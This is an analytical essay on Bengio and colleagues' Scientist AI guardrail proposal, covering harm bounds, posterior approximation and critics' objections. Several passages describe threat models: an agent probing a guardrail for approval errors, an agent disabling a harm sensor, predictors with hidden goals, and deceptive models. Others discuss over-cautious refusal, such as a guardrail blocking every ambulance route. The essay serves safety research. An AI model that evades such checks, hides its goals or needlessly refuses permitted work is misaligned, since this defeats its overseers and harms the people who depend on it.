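R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks have random starting weights, and training can multiply that share by at most C. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor after training is at most one in a million. The bound holds because if no band has a share above C × R after training, neither does the whole collection.

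Showing that C and R are small is the hard part, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. For R, they argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 0.01 and all were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

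They stress that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If a network treats flattery as harmless, that one flaw could produce all 10,000 errors. If one network in 1,000 within some band had the flaw, R would be at least 0.001. They acknowledge a version of this problem in the paper's appendix, where they note that dangerous predictors could be common if the training loss barely penalizes the errors they need.

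The argument about C is that nothing in training rewards danger, which is a good reason not to expect training to search for an escape plan. The argument is weaker if danger happens to correlate with something that training does favor, such as a simple but mistaken way of judging people's intentions.

Bengio and colleagues propose testing the argument by searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. The search would also be difficult at low losses, because a network with random weights almost never predicts well.

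A simpler result needs no assumption about C. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, and its guardrail approaches one based on that posterior. But one must still assume that the exact-posterior guardrail keeps the total risk acceptable, because many answers that each add a little risk could together exceed the limit, as in the bandit experiment.

The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues exclude errors caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, malicious prompts, training data chosen to cause harm, agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. They also measure safety by the posterior rather than by the unknown truth. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a predictor that misses it may still count as safe.

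LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise calls the result "not an absolute guarantee". It also states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor, but the whole system becomes safer by withholding answers, including some accurate ones.

### Including the truth

The 2024 harm bounds and the case for Scientist AI's accuracy both assume realizability, meaning the true theory is among those considered. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by allowing theories of any length in natural language, mathematics or computer code. Every known scientific model can be expressed this way, so the defense is about as strong as one could hope for.

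But a longer list makes the harm bound more cautious. If the prior halves with each bit of a theory's length, a 100-bit theory, about a dozen characters of text, has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A 95% guarantee would then need α below 4 × 10⁻³². A complete theory of the world would be far longer, so α would have to be even lower. With such a low cut-off, almost any theory that the data have not ruled out could block an action.

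A shorter list of theories may not include the true one. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that the posterior then concentrates on the theories whose predictions about observations are closest to the truth. Those theories can still be badly wrong about harm. Suppose a drug is deadly for people with a rare condition, but nobody in the data had the condition and no theory on the list accounts for it. The theories could predict all the recorded outcomes well, but even the most pessimistic one would miss the danger.

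The existing theorem requires complete theories. One of the paper's open problems is to find bounds that need only partial theories, and solving it would remove much of the difficulty. People often do something similar when they imagine how an action could go wrong even though they lack a complete model of the world.

Scientist AI's data could include reports of experiments that people have run, and it could suggest further experiments for people to carry out. Some critics doubt that a system that only observes could learn causal theories, but for these reasons the objection is too strong for Scientist AI. Where the direction of causation remains unclear, it should keep several causal graphs in its posterior.

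### Finding the pessimistic theory

No computer can calculate a posterior over every theory that someone could write down. The 2025 plan is to train a neural network to generate theories with approximately the right probabilities. Bengio and colleagues compare this to finding all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter, since a mountain may remain undiscovered unless one visits every point. They would reduce the risk of missing a theory by giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates. At the time, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields.

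Leaving out one theory can make the bound far too low. Without Theory 3, the average risk in the earlier example falls from 0.111 to 0.023, and the bound with α = 0.05 falls from 0.9 to 0.05. According to the 2024 paper, approximating the cautious set is also much harder than approximating the posterior.

In an online discussion of Bengio's proposal, critics argued that a small ensemble would do about as well because it is roughly a few samples from the posterior. One participant recalled that someone had tried Bayesian inference on top of a large language model's internal features in 2021 and found no improvement over an ensemble.

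This works less well when theories with small posteriors matter. If each network were an independent sample, five networks would all miss a theory with a posterior of 0.1 in 59% of cases, while 50 networks would miss it in only 0.5%. For a theory with a posterior of 0.005, a 99% chance of including it would take about 920 networks. Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles resemble the posterior only moderately, so the real number could be higher.

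Defenders replied that if one could compute the posterior, one could choose how improbable a theory must be before the guardrail ignores it, and adjust that limit to the stakes. The critics answered that one can also adjust an ordinary classifier's threshold. They added that if the limit is very low, some theory will predict harm in any situation people don't understand, so the guardrail will block everything new. Both sides have a point, because a small ensemble can't provide the theorem's guarantee, but that guarantee may require so much caution that nobody would use the guardrail.

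Approximation errors are more dangerous when an agent can search for them. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, and its errors are independent. An agent that tries 1,000 harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem in the 2024 paper. The attacks by Feng and colleagues showed that people can target a network's uncertainty as well as its answers. According to the 2026 paper's accuracy result, confident mistakes become rare among the questions the system normally receives, but an agent looking for loopholes would ask different ones.

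### Deciding what counts as harm

The 2024 theorems need data that carry information about harm, but they don't need a written definition of it. Bengio and colleagues leave producing such data to future work. In the 2026 paper, people choose the harmful event and can describe it in ordinary language, while the posterior covers several interpretations of that description. For example, if a company forbids "damage to customers", the system might consider both financial loss and loss of privacy.

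Critics in the online discussion replied that specifying the right range of interpretations is hardly easier than specifying a single one. A system that accepted every conceivable definition of harm would be safe but useless. The 2026 paper accepts part of this objection. It calls the choice of harmful event a very difficult question that it does not resolve, and says that a definition able to withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

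The objection is weaker for narrow harms, because people can agree fairly well on whether a program deleted a database or a drone hit a person. The objection is stronger for manipulation or unfair influence, where people may disagree even when they know all the facts.

Inaction can also cause harm. If an ambulance service uses the guardrail to approve routes and it rejects all of them, a patient may die. One participant in the discussion replied that an early AI system need not be able to take over a burning airplane, because it could still do valuable work such as inventing technology. That argument is sensible for a research assistant but not for a system that already runs essential services.

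The 2026 version compares the risk of answering with the risk of withholding an answer, but Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the conservative choice and say that situations where it isn't need a separate analysis. Too much caution could also cause harm indirectly. If the system keeps refusing to act, its operators may loosen the limit until the system becomes useful, and the original guarantee may then no longer apply.

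### Reading what a theory predicts

A guardrail has to determine whether a theory predicts harm. This is easy for the bandit, where each theory gives the probability of an explosion. But if a theory describes the world in terms that people do not understand, its predictions may contain the answer without anyone being able to find it. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and some critics in the online discussion considered it the hardest part of Bengio's proposal. They pointed out that making a large network Bayesian does not make it easier to interpret.

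Records of harm do not solve this problem. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare two theories, one in which the harm variable means that harm occurred and one in which it means that a sensor recorded harm. While the sensor works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative probabilities stay the same. If an agent disables the sensor and then causes harm, the data make the theory about recordings more probable relative to the other.

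A sufficiently cautious set would contain both theories until the sensor first fails, so the guardrail could block the first attempt at tampering if the correct theory counts tampering as harm. Supporters in the discussion similarly argued that one can be cautious across many ways of judging harm without knowing which is correct. This is probably the best argument for a posterior here, but it works only if the correct way of judging harm is among those considered and has enough prior probability.

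Scientist AI is designed so that its theories are readable from the start. When it reasons at length, it must state in ordinary language the unobserved facts it relies on, assign them probabilities and use those probabilities in its answer. Someone could then ask why it rated an action as safe and check each step. Bengio and colleagues say in the 2026 paper that this only partly solves the problem, because a network could hold knowledge that never appears in its statements. They argue that a network with such hidden knowledge would need many coordinated errors to cause serious harm, so the system's safety again depends on C and R being small.

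### Deception by a trained model

One researcher who had worked on Bayesian methods for more than two years made a more general criticism. He concluded that they offer little help against the most serious problem, deception, in which a trained model hides its real goals. He also observed that Bayesian deep learning tends to lag years behind the leading systems. A future AI system might combine many networks, and the whole might not be Bayesian even if each network were. He thought fewer than 1% of alignment researchers should work in this area, mainly as a hedge in case current methods stop improving.

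The criticism is valid for the usual Bayesian neural networks. If all the probable networks behave well in training and badly later, averaging them will not help, and their agreement will keep the epistemic uncertainty low.

The 2026 paper does address deception. Its method trains a model from random weights instead of starting with an existing language model, to avoid imitating human goals, and removes the training signal that could reward influence over the world. The posterior gives training a target that does not depend on the effects of the model's answers. But much of the protection comes from removing the signal, which does not require Bayes's theorem. Bengio and colleagues say that some non-Bayesian approaches would probably also produce predictors that are indifferent to consequences.

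A hidden goal could also enter through the posterior if a theory that explains the data well also contains instructions for some later purpose. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that such instructions lengthen the theory, and that ten extra bits reduce its prior by a factor of 1,024. They add that planning would use computation the network needs for accurate predictions. Both effects make elaborate hidden plans less likely. But a theory of human society must already describe people who deceive and pursue goals, and reusing that description might take few extra bits. Bengio and colleagues call for more research on the threat.

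The other two criticisms remain largely unanswered. Training a new system from random weights, on data that somebody must first relabel, could leave it well behind its competitors. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so falling behind would also make it less safe. Their short-term plan is to adapt existing language models as guardrails, which would be quicker but would give up the protection of starting from scratch. The patchwork problem arises once the predictor becomes part of an agent, and the 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work.
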